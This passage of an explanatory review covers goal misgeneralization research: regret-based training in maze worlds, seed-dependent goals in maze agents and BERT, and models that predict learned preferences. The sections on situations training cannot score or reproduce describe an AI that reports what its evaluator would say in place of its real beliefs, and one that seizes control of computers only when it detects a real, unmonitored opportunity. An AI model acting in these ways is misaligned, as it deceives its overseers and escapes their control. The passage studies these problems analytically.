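The proof is this short because the objective nearly contains the conclusion. A policy that does almost as well as possible in its worst level does so in every level. It is harder to find such a policy and meet the theorem's conditions. The training levels must include the kinds that the agent will meet later, and the reward must be correct in them. The adversary must also find the worst levels, though the guarantee weakens only in proportion to how far the adversary falls short.

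Hidden information weakens the guarantee too. If the cheese is behind one of two identical doors, the mouse will sometimes choose the wrong one whatever its goal, so no policy can reduce the regret to zero. Once the mouse's regret in other mazes is below this unavoidable amount, the objective does not reward further improvement there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refined version of the objective could deal with this.

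An agent with small regret can still do harm. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object to measuring any agent against the best possible one, because the comparison can't separate an agent that is less useful than it could be from one that does damage. They suggest first comparing the agent with what would have happened if nobody had deployed one. Suppose the best agent would be worth 100 to its designers and a regret bound guarantees at least 95. If having no agent is worth 60, the guarantee ensures that the designers are much better off, but if having no agent is worth 98, an agent could meet the guarantee and still leave them worse off.

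### Results in the mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three small grid worlds modelled on earlier experiments. In the first, the proxy was the top left corner, where the cheese usually lay. In the second, the proxy was a dish, which usually held the cheese. The third was a version of the keys-and-chests maze. Its ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and its distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wasted time. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

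Agents trained in the ordinary way, on a fixed mixture of levels, learned the proxy goal unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of the mixture in the corner and key worlds, or about 1% in the dish world. Below those shares, they still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly by the proxy goal on distinguishing ones, so they were still capable but had learned the wrong goal. The earlier CoinRun experiment found that 2% was enough, but it tested no smaller share above zero.

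These failures differ from the original CoinRun result, where the proxy fitted every training level. The training settings imply that each agent in the corner world met about 1.6 million mazes. When 1% of these, or around 16,000, had the cheese at a random spot, the agents still learned to go to the corner. The reward distinguished between the two goals in those mazes, but too weakly for ordinary training to produce the intended one. The record therefore contradicted the rule that the agents learned, unlike the cases that a sceptic like Kripke's asks about, where the record fits both rules.

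Longer training helped a little. In the dish world, with a share of 0.1%, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps, the length of the main runs. At smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most of the regret-based methods had achieved within 200 million. Those methods take roughly twice as much computing time per training step, so the longer ordinary runs still used more computing time in total.

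The researchers tried two regret-based methods. One stores levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and replays them. The other, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of such levels, for example by moving a wall. In most cases both methods raised the share of distinguishing levels well above that in the original mixture, and the agents learned the intended goal from mixtures where ordinary training failed. In the corner world, every regret-based method succeeded when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the original mixture, and some succeeded at lower shares.

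The most successful combination was ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best possible reward in each level. It was robust in all three worlds, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. But this calculation is possible only because the worlds are small. For keys and chests, the program evaluated 21,600 possible orders of collection per level. Nobody has a comparable way to work out the best possible result for a task such as writing software.

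Without the exact calculation, the methods estimate the best possible reward from the highest reward the agent has obtained in that level. This worked badly with keys and chests, and ACCEL did worse with this estimate than ordinary training did. Suppose a level allows three chests, but the agent has never opened more than one because it spends its time on keys. The estimated regret is then 1 − 1 = 0, although the true regret is two chests, so the adversary passes over a level that would correct the agent.

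*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) addresses this problem and restates the condition behind such guarantees. If the rewards meet certain requirements, the agent can solve every solvable level once it and the adversary reach a Nash equilibrium, a point where neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. Training may stop long before that point. Some of the agents in the corner world still had blind spots, places where they failed to get the cheese.

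The adversary also depends on what the level generator can produce. Every method failed when the mixture had no levels that distinguished the cheese from the corner and edits could not create any. When ACCEL's edits could move the cheese anywhere, it succeeded even from a mixture with no such levels. So designers don't need to know that the corner is a proxy, but their level generator must be able to put the cheese elsewhere.

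In the main dish experiment, the network's input showed the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, which gave the network a slight bias towards the dish. When the input showed the dish's position only once, ordinary training was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Each extra copy made ordinary training more likely to fail, while the regret-based methods did about equally well throughout. The amount of data needed to fix a goal therefore depends on how strongly the network is biased towards the alternatives, and a good choice of data can overcome that bias.

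### Situations that training cannot score

All of these remedies need a correct reward in situations where the goals lead to different behavior. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where nobody can provide one. Its example is an AI that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels, all of which are right. The AI might learn to report whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say about it. Its reports would differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

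Adding such code to the training set would make matters worse, because the engineer would label it correct and an AI would earn more reward by predicting the engineer's opinion than by reporting the fault. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an AI can learn to predict, every AI that is optimal by the training signal in all circumstances will imitate the evaluator instead of reporting its own beliefs.

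Minimax regret does not solve this problem, because it measures regret by the same reward. An honest AI has high regret on the subtly faulty code under the engineer's labels, while an AI that imitates the engineer has none. An adversary looking for high regret would pick those examples, and training on them would remove the honesty. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the reward is reliable in distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases.

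Developers could leave out all the code that the engineer can't judge, but both goals would then fit the training set perfectly. Friedl and colleagues have a second result for this situation. If two goals lead to the same best behaviour throughout training but very different behaviour elsewhere, a training method that can produce any agent that is optimal in training may produce one with the wrong goal. The proof assumes that the method doesn't favour any of these agents over the others, so someone who believes in strong inductive biases can accept the proof and deny that real training meets this assumption. The result shows that the wrong goal is possible but doesn't give a probability for it.

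Better tools can move some cases out of this category. Friedl and colleagues use the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in Uranus's orbit before seeing it through a telescope in 1846. A program that reliably detected the subtle faults would similarly let the engineer score them. But the researchers doubt that people will ever be able to observe every fact they want to ask an AI about.

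### Situations that training cannot reproduce

Other situations would be easy to score but hard to stage. Suppose designers want to know what an AI would do if it really could take control of a company's computers without anyone stopping it. They can build an imitation of that situation and reward the AI for leaving the controls alone. If the imitation gives the AI exactly the same inputs as the real situation, a fixed policy must respond the same way to both, because its response depends only on its inputs. Training in the imitation then counts as training for the real case.

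But if the AI can tell real opportunities to take control from imitations, "never take control" and "take control only when the opportunity is real" earn the same reward in every imitation. More imitations of the same quality can't separate these goals, and neither can an adversary, because it can only choose among situations it can create. The theorem covers any mixture of the available levels, but not other levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say designers may need other assumptions if all the levels available before deployment are non-distinguishing. They point to work in which an agent detects an unfamiliar situation and asks an expert what to do.

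This limit depends on how realistic the simulation is and how well the AI can detect its flaws. More realistic simulations would let training cover more situations, but more capable systems might notice flaws that earlier ones missed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable AI to make better adversaries, which could find or build rare situations that human designers would overlook. That would help with situations that are hard to think of, but not with those that no simulation can reproduce convincingly.

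The CoinRun agents alone don't show that learned goals are arbitrary, because a modest change to the training data gave most of them the intended goal. The case for arbitrariness is stronger when goals differ only in situations that training can't include or can't score, since no amount of the available data will separate those goals. Even then, the outcome need not be arbitrary. Maze agents that had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line usually went for the gem, although they had no training data on that choice either. People who favour inductive biases as an explanation can cite such regularities, but they can't attribute them to the reward. For any goal that the data leave open, they have to show that the bias is strong enough to settle it and does so the same way in every training run.

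## Whether retraining with another random seed changes the goal

If inductive bias determines whatever part of the goal the training signal doesn't, agents that differ only in their random seed should learn the same goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in the maze experiment where agents trained to reach a yellow line later went for a yellow gem instead of a red line. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes. Most agents navigated mazes well regardless of seed, but which objects they went for often depended on the seed.

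### A simpler maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek first reran the original experiment. The agents again went for the gem, but they often couldn't see the line. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 × 64 before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 large mazes, shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. The original result is therefore weaker evidence of a preference for colour than it seems.

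They built a simpler version in which every maze is 5 × 5 and both objects stay visible. The mazes have no dead ends, so an agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. They also redrew the objects in pure colours, since the original line and gem were slightly different shades of yellow. Training an agent in this version took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made hundreds of repeats practical.

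In the basic experiment, researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The seed set both each network's starting weights and its training mazes, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Each agent then faced the same 1,000 new mazes, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first. They measured ability by the number of steps an agent took. Trained agents needed about 4 on average, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random.

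An agent heading for one object sometimes walks over the other by accident. This happened about 20% of the time when the second object was invisible, so the researchers counted 80% as a full preference. With 1,000 mazes per agent, sampling noise has a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points, which is too small to explain the difference between an agent that scores 80% and one that scores 50%.

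### What stayed the same and what changed

Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Several had no preference but still reached an object efficiently. On its own, this result would suggest that retraining usually produces the same goal.

The researchers then gave the same agents a green line instead of the red one. Many now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem, and most were as capable as before. The agents had already learned different things in training, but the test with the red line hadn't shown this. How much we can learn from agreement between runs therefore depends on the tests used.

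The explanation lies in how the agents receive pictures. Each picture arrives as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line through either channel. On a black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Bright | Bright |
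| Yellow gem | Bright | Bright |
| Red line | Bright | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Bright |

An agent that relies on the green channel can't detect the red line, so it heads for the gem. To a human observer, it seems to prefer colour to shape.

To test this idea, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents with black backgrounds in place of the game's textured ones. Many agents had no strong preference between a red line and a green line, and the rest split roughly evenly. The agents that favoured the green line over the red line also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, as they would if they relied on the green channel. This relationship accounted for 56% of the variation between agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the choice of channel arbitrary, since either channel was enough to find the yellow line.

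The choice of channel doesn't explain everything. The gem is bright in both channels, so an agent that looked only for brightness in one of them would either prefer the gem or have no preference. Yet many agents with textured backgrounds preferred the green line, so they may also have learned something about shape or about the contrast between channels. One agent trained on black backgrounds preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which also suggests that it had learned something about shape.

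In another experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so only the red channel showed the line. They expected no goal misgeneralization, because the agents had only one channel to use. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went to the line and half to the gem. The two objects are equally bright in the red channel, so the agents must have been responding to the shape or to the green in the yellow line. The researchers say they don't know why the agents split.

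### One agent in 500

Some goals appeared very rarely. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three color channels, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when each of the two lines was visible in only one channel. In a separate batch trained on a red line, one agent capably pursued a blue line when the alternative was a green one.

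The researchers found these outliers by searching 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual, and with that many comparisons some agent will always look odd. They dismiss one of these outliers, an agent whose preferences among three colours seemed circular, as almost surely a statistical artefact. The evidence for the agent that preferred the white gem is more convincing, since its preference was strong over 1,000 mazes. But a single case gives only a very rough estimate of how often such agents appear.

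If the true rate is 1 in 500, the chance of seeing at least one such agent in n runs is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{500}\right)^n$$

The chance of seeing this behaviour at least once is about 2% in ten training runs and 18% in a hundred, so even a researcher who retrains an agent a hundred times would probably never see it.

### Earlier results from language and vision

Researchers had already found similar differences in networks that classify text and pictures, which learn rules but don't pursue goals. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned, or further trained, 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies had the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small added classifier and the order of the training examples.

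On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested the copies on sentences that penalise the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other made from the same words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with the subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

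Other results barely varied. All 100 copies scored between 0% and 4% on passive sentences, wrongly accepting, for instance, that "the senators were helped by the managers" implies "the senators helped the managers". They were nearly always correct when the shortcut gave the right answer. So every copy had learned the unintended shortcut to some extent, and the seed affected how much the copy relied on it and for which kinds of sentence.

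McCoy and colleagues think the networks varied because many solutions were equally attractive, making the choice among them "essentially arbitrary". According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that these 100 copies fall into two groups. One group made some use of grammar, while the other treated a sentence as little more than a bag of words. The groups occupy separate "basins", regions of weight settings where training error is low, separated by settings where it is higher. If that is right, the seed largely determined which of two basins a copy ended up in, a much narrower choice than among all the rules that fit the data.

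In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for the same pattern in many kinds of system. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on data like the training data. They retrained each model several times with small changes such as a new seed, confirmed that the scores on ordinary test data matched, and then ran "stress tests" on unusual inputs.

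In one experiment, researchers pretrained a larger version of BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each result 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 models did almost equally well on the ordinary test, where their ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. However, the correlation between a model's associations of professions with gender and American employment statistics ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. On a related task, models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble one another, so the pretraining seed had an effect that fine-tuning did not remove.

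The evidence was weaker for ten models for diagnosing skin conditions. They varied more on some skin types than overall, but sampling noise could explain most of that. D'Amour and colleagues found a possible systematic difference for only one skin type, and they describe this analysis as exploratory.

D'Amour and colleagues' method of comparing models trained with different seeds can also miss underspecification entirely. If a strong inductive bias leads to the same unintended rule with every seed, the retrained models will behave alike, even though the intended rule fits the training data equally well. They therefore treat variation between seeds as a conservative indicator of underspecification.

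### The argument that seed variation is harmless

In *Calibrated Chaos*, Jordan (2023) argues that most variation between training runs is harmless. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Average accuracy was about 94.4%, but some seeds exceeded 95%, which looks like a real advantage.

Jordan split the test pictures into two halves to check whether some random seeds really produce better networks. The quarter of networks that did best on the first half did only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second, so their lead on the first half was mostly luck with those particular pictures. He estimates that accuracy on an unlimited test set would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 percentage points between runs.

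The networks still made different mistakes. In a longer version of the training, two networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of the test pictures. When Jordan kept the seed the same and multiplied one starting weight by 1.001 in one network, the two disagreed on 5.14%. Training is so sensitive to its starting point that a tiny change has almost the same effect as a new seed. Overall accuracy hardly differed between networks because the mistakes on different pictures were nearly independent and averaged out.

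Jordan also shows that the size of the variation is predictable. Suppose that a share q of runs classify a certain kind of picture as a cat, and that a share q of those pictures really are cats. Jordan calls this calibration, and it roughly holds in practice. With only two classes, a randomly chosen run is wrong about such a picture with probability

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

For any one picture, the variance between runs in whether the answer is wrong is q(1 − q), or half the error rate. If mistakes on different pictures are independent, averaging over n test pictures gives

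$$\text{variance of the test error} \approx \frac{\text{average error rate}}{2n}$$

With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 pictures, the standard deviation is about 0.16 percentage points. Jordan tried the formula on 511 two-class tasks he made by regrouping the CIFAR-10 classes, and it closely matched the variation he observed.

These results are good evidence that changing the seed rarely makes an image classifier better or worse at its ordinary task. They are much weaker evidence about goals, since two agents can do equally well in training and still pursue different things elsewhere. Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, and found that accuracy varied several times as much on sketches and other pictures unlike those in training as on ordinary photographs. He writes that the reason is unknown. He also found large real differences between runs when fine-tuning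 the larger BERT model, even on ordinary test data.

The table compares variation on ordinary and shifted tests. McCoy and colleagues' figures are ranges from the lowest score to the highest, and the others are standard deviations in percentage points.

| Study | Model | Runs | Ordinary test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues | BERT | 100 | 83.6–84.8% | 0–66% (subject and object swapped) |
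| D'Amour and colleagues | Image classifier | 50 | 0.1 | 2.4 (pixelated pictures) |
| D'Amour and colleagues | Larger image classifier | 30 | 0.1 | 1.9 (altered contrast) |
| Jordan | Image classifier | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.26 (sketches) |

Jordan's figures exclude the noise from a limited test set, so they aren't directly comparable with D'Amour and colleagues'. The shifted tests in the table are also among those with the most variation. On brightened pictures, the standard deviation for D'Amour and colleagues' smaller image classifier was only 0.3 points. Variation was greatest on the swapped sentences. McCoy and colleagues chose these because two rules that agree on most of the training data give opposite answers on them. The yellow gem and the green line create the same kind of conflict for the maze agents.

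### Varying goals with predictable shares

These experiments support calling learned goals "random" in two senses. A goal can vary between training runs, and the reward therefore does not explain it. But nearly all of the agents pursued something related to the intended goal, in that it shared a colour channel or a shape with the object they had trained on.

Nor do the results show that goals are unpredictable, because the share of runs that lead to each goal may follow a regular pattern. D'Amour and colleagues give a simple example from epidemiology. In a standard model of an epidemic, the number of infections at first grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days that a person stays infectious. Early data reveal only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But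 if almost everyone is susceptible at the start, the largest share of people infected at once is

$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}$$

That is about 30% for the first pair of values and 4.5% for the second.

D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to early data by gradient descent, starting from different values of D. The starting value determined the forecast, and nobody could tell from the data which forecast was right. How the researchers drew the starting values substantially affected how often each kind of forecast appeared. Someone who knew how they drew those values could in principle calculate what share of runs would predict a severe epidemic, without knowing what the next run would predict.

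The maze agents show some of the same regularity. With the original textured backgrounds, the agents treated red and green lines very differently when the alternative was a yellow gem. This difference was much smaller with black backgrounds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the original difference to the textures, whose colours are unevenly spread across the three channels. Changing the backgrounds therefore seems to have changed how many runs led to each preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then correctly predicted that grey backgrounds, which make lines visible in all three channels, would also remove the difference, though the agents lost much more of their ability.

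How much the result depends on the seed also depends partly on the type of network. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which McCoy and others trained 100 copies of each of six network types on data that fit two different rules. Some types consistently learned the same rule, while others varied considerably from run to run. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a stronger inductive bias and training data that cover more kinds of sentence could reduce this variation.

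These results come from small systems. The largest language model has 340 million parameters, and the maze agents are far simpler. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expect that seeds could also produce unusual behaviour in the most advanced models, but note that retraining such models hundreds of times would be infeasible. Even with BERT, D'Amour and colleagues could vary the pretraining seed only five times. Five runs are enough to show that the seed matters, but if half of all seeds led to a certain goal, five runs would still all agree about 6% of the time.

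## Whether a learned goal can be predicted before it shows

Even if a random seed can change what an agent pursues, its usual goal might still be predictable from how its designers trained it. Such predictions would answer a common complaint that the term "inductive bias" only renames the problem. Gordon and Desjardins quote a 1980 definition of a bias as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another "other than strict consistency with the instances". This defines a bias by what it is not, which makes it similar to what Parsons called a residual category.

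In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues admit that their account "does not predict in advance" whether training will produce the intended goal or another one. They add that inductive biases usually make one of them much more likely, and that understanding those biases better might let researchers predict which. Such predictions would also be the best reply to the complaint that the account can't predict goals in advance. A bias explains a goal if someone can state the bias first and then use it to correctly predict what an untested agent will pursue.

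Explanations that come after the result don't meet this standard. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, the forum post that raised the idea of an Occam's razor, suggests that agents learn the simplest goal that works in training, and supports this with games whose results were already known. For CoinRun, it compares "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level" with "go to the end of the level", which is clearly simpler. But "pick up the coin" would also have worked in training, and it isn't obviously more complicated than "go to the end of the level". Someone who didn't know the result could have used simplicity to predict either goal.

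The post's second example involves an agent that collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. The agent trained in 25-step rounds, when monsters were nearly always present, and then played 200-step rounds, in which the monsters were often all destroyed early. It kept collecting shields it no longer needed, and the post takes this to mean that it had learned the simple goal of collecting shields and apples. *Goal Misgeneralization*, which reported the experiment, places the agent's goal in the middle of a range from always preferring shields to preferring them only while monsters are present. A rule that agents learn the simplest goal doesn't predict an intermediate goal like this.

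### A mouse with two goals

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to do better. They studied one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained on the game in which a mouse looks for cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

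In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Alexander Turner (TurnTrout), who supervised the project, asked readers to write down what they expected before the team published its results. One commenter predicted that the mouse would generally head for the top right but turn aside for cheese within about five squares. The commenter thought the main factor would be straight-line distance from the cheese, not distance along the maze's paths. The commenter had talked with the team and warned that they might have picked up spoilers, so the forecast was not fully blind.

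Mini and colleagues then looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point, which they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model did better using three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
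- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the decision square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese

On mazes the researchers had not used to fit it, this model was right 82.4% of the time. Its error rate was 17.6% instead of 28.6%, which is a real improvement but far from a complete account of the mouse's choices.

The commenter was right that distance mattered but wrong about which distance mattered most. The most useful one was from the cheese to the corner, and accuracy fell to 75.9% without it. Leaving out either of the other two lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, because they are so closely related that each can mostly replace the other. Mini and colleagues are more confident that the number of steps affects the mouse than that the straight-line distance to the decision square does. They suspect that both do, although a mouse that planned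 perfectly would generally be affected only by the number of steps.

The team also checked 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, including the original one. In all 13, the mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when it was further from the corner or more steps away, which suggests that this kind of training regularly produces the pattern. However, the statistical model can predict what a mouse will do in a new maze only after researchers have watched it, or one like it, in many other mazes, where both of its goals have already shown.

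Looking inside the network might reveal a goal earlier. About halfway through, the network represents the maze as 128 small grids of numbers, and Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of these have high values where the cheese is. To test whether the mouse used these grids, they replaced the values in them with values from a different maze. The swap changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place in both. So the grids affect behaviour mostly, but not only, by tracking the cheese.

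The researchers could also often send the mouse to a chosen place in the maze by raising the one activation, out of 32,768, that corresponded to that place. This worked less well for places far from the usual path to the top right. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

These experiments are good evidence that part of the network represents the cheese and helps steer the mouse towards it, but weaker evidence that anyone could have read the mouse's goals from its network in advance. The researchers knew to look for cheese because they had seen the mouse pursue it. The grids also track the cheese in mazes where the mouse ignores it, so finding them would not have been enough to predict whether the mouse would pursue it.

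### Coloured shapes, one after another

Predicting an agent's preferences from its training alone is harder. Jason Brown and Edward Young attempted this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They trained agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it earned a reward of 1, and every other step earned a reward of −0.1. There were three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), giving 12 possible goals.

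The researchers trained 12 agents on one goal each. They then made 96 copies of these agents and trained each copy on a second goal, which was always red or black. They trained another 190 agents with a second, worthless object in some of their mazes, for a total of 298.

To find out what each agent preferred, Brown and Young put it in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 rounds with every pair.

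The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent picks one object over the other. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This is notable because most of the agents whose mazes had no worthless objects had never had to choose between two objects in training.

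Shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were black too. But the preference for shape depended on the goal. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and cared only a little about diamonds.

Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew, and the preference for the new feature grew much less than usual. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross preferred red even more strongly than before, but its preference for crosses was far weaker than that of an agent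 trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two goals could therefore change an agent's preferences considerably if the goals shared a feature, but made little difference otherwise.

### A model of how the preferences form

Psychologists know a similar effect, called blocking, from experiments on animals. If a rat has learned that a light means food, and a tone then starts to accompany the light, the rat learns little about the tone because it already expects the food. Robert Rescorla's 1972 theory of learning explains blocking as a result of animals learning from the gap between what they expect and what they get. Brown and Young based their model on the same idea.

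Their model gives each object x a value v for an agent. If φ lists the object's features as ones and zeros, then

$$v_x = \phi_x \cdot S w$$

where w is a list of ten numbers that changes during training, and S is a fixed table that the same kind of agent always shares. S controls how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature spills over onto others. When the agent has to choose between objects a and b, the model predicts that it will reach a first with probability

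$$P(a) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{1 + e^{v_a} + e^{v_b}}$$

The 1 in the denominator represents the option of reaching neither.

The model then simulates training. If p is the probability that the agent reaches its training goal g, each simulated step changes w by

$$\Delta w = (1 - \tau v_g)\, p(1-p)\, S^{T}\phi_g$$

The constant τ represents how imperfectly agents pursue even the goals they trained on. Learning stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ, just as the rat stops learning once it fully expects the food. If the agent's liking for red things already brings the goal close to that value, the agent learns little about crosses.

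If training continues until learning stops, the whole simulation reduces to one formula for the change in any object's value:

$$v_x^{\text{after}} = v_x^{\text{before}} + \frac{k(x,g)}{k(g,g)}\left(\frac{1}{\tau} - v_g^{\text{before}}\right)$$

Here k(x, g) = φₓ · SSᵀφ_g measures how similar the two objects are for this kind of network. Training on a goal raises the value of other objects in proportion to this similarity.

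### One prediction with numbers

Suppose an agent trains on a red cross and then has to choose between a blue cross and a red ring, each of which shares one feature with the goal. Objects start with negative values because an untrained agent isn't drawn to any of them. The red cross starts at −1.383, and training has to raise its value by 2.816 to reach 1/τ, which is 1.433 with the constants that Brown and Young fitted.

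The red cross has a similarity of 12.570 with itself, 7.866 with the blue cross and 3.095 with the red ring. The new values are

$$v_{\text{blue cross}} = -1.190 + \frac{7.866}{12.570} \times 2.816 \approx 0.57$$

$$v_{\text{red ring}} = -2.035 + \frac{3.095}{12.570} \times 2.816 \approx -1.34$$

With these values, the choice formula predicts that the agent will reach the blue cross first in 58% of rounds, the red ring first in 9%, and neither in 33%.

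Suppose the agent had trained on a red diamond before the red cross. Applying the formula twice gives the last column of the table.

| Object | Value before training | After red cross only | After red diamond, then red cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | −1.38 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Blue cross | −1.19 | 0.57 | −0.79 |
| Red ring | −2.03 | −1.34 | −0.16 |

This agent should reach the red ring in 37% of rounds and the blue cross in 20%. Both agents finished training on the same goal and value it equally, but the model predicts they will make opposite choices. The first stage had already made red valuable, so the second stage taught this agent much less about crosses.

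The direction of this change matches what the researchers saw in the agent that moved from a red diamond to a red cross. But the calculation is not a forecast, because the researchers fitted these constants to all 298 agents, including the two in the example.

### Whether the model forecast anything

The model has only 57 fitted constants for 298 agents with 276 pairs each. Brown and Young measured its errors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when predicted and observed probabilities match and grows as they differ. On all the data, the model scored 0.151, compared with 0.368 for giving every outcome the same probability. Fitting the best possible scores to each agent's observed behaviour would still have given 0.092. The model closed about 79% of the gap between uniform guessing and that limit, but its predicted probabilities were still off by about 20 percentage points on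 average.

Those figures show how well the model fits known results. To see whether it could forecast, the researchers also tested it on agents that they had left out of the fitting:

| Fitted to | Tested on | Error of the model | Error of uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of training histories | The remaining quarter | 0.153 | 0.368 |
| Agents with one training stage | Agents with two stages | 0.185 | 0.378 |
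| Agents trained without worthless objects | Agents trained with them | 0.154 | 0.366 |

The second row is the most impressive because the model had no data on what happens when an agent changes goals, yet it predicted the preferences of agents that had changed goals much better than chance. This is the kind of result needed to answer the complaint about relabelling, since the researchers measured a bias in one set of agents and used it to predict what other agents would pursue.

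It was not a blind forecast, though, because all of the agents already existed and the model allows for spill-over between features, which the researchers had observed in the same experiments. A stricter test would be to publish predictions for new kinds of training before anyone runs the training, as Turner asked his readers to do.

A version of the model that used only the last goal did much worse on two-stage agents, with an error of 0.264, so what an agent learned earlier clearly matters. A commenter on the forum post about simple goals had suggested that the order of learning might matter too. Order does have an effect, but it explains only a small part of the differences between agents. A version that ignored the order of the two stages did nearly as well as the full model on all the data (0.153 against 0.151), though somewhat worse when predicting two-stage agents from one-stage ones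 (0.202 against 0.185).

Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. Some of the remaining error could come from chance differences between runs, which no model based on training history could predict. The experiment can't separate that error from error caused by flaws in the model.

### Beyond small mazes

The numbers do not seem to carry over even from one maze game to another. The agent trained on a yellow line seemed to go by colour, whereas Brown and Young's agents mostly relied more on shape. Both sets of agents used convolutional networks, a common design for processing images, but the two games drew their objects differently. Someone who concluded from the first experiment that agents generally go by colour would have made bad predictions about the second.

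The method might work for other kinds of systems even if the numbers don't apply to them. Researchers could measure the biases of each new kind of system and use them to predict the effects of further training, but they would need to know which features to measure. In the mazes, every object combines one colour and one shape, and the model assumes that their values add up. It can't make predictions about a new shape until some agents have been tested with it. Nobody has a comparable list of the features that matter for a language model, though persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits, are one candidate.

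Brown and Young's 298 agents had only 4.8 million weights each. Measuring biases this way in large models would also be too expensive, so developers would have to use much smaller models. But Brown and Young tried only one size of network, so their results don't show whether biases stay the same as networks grow.

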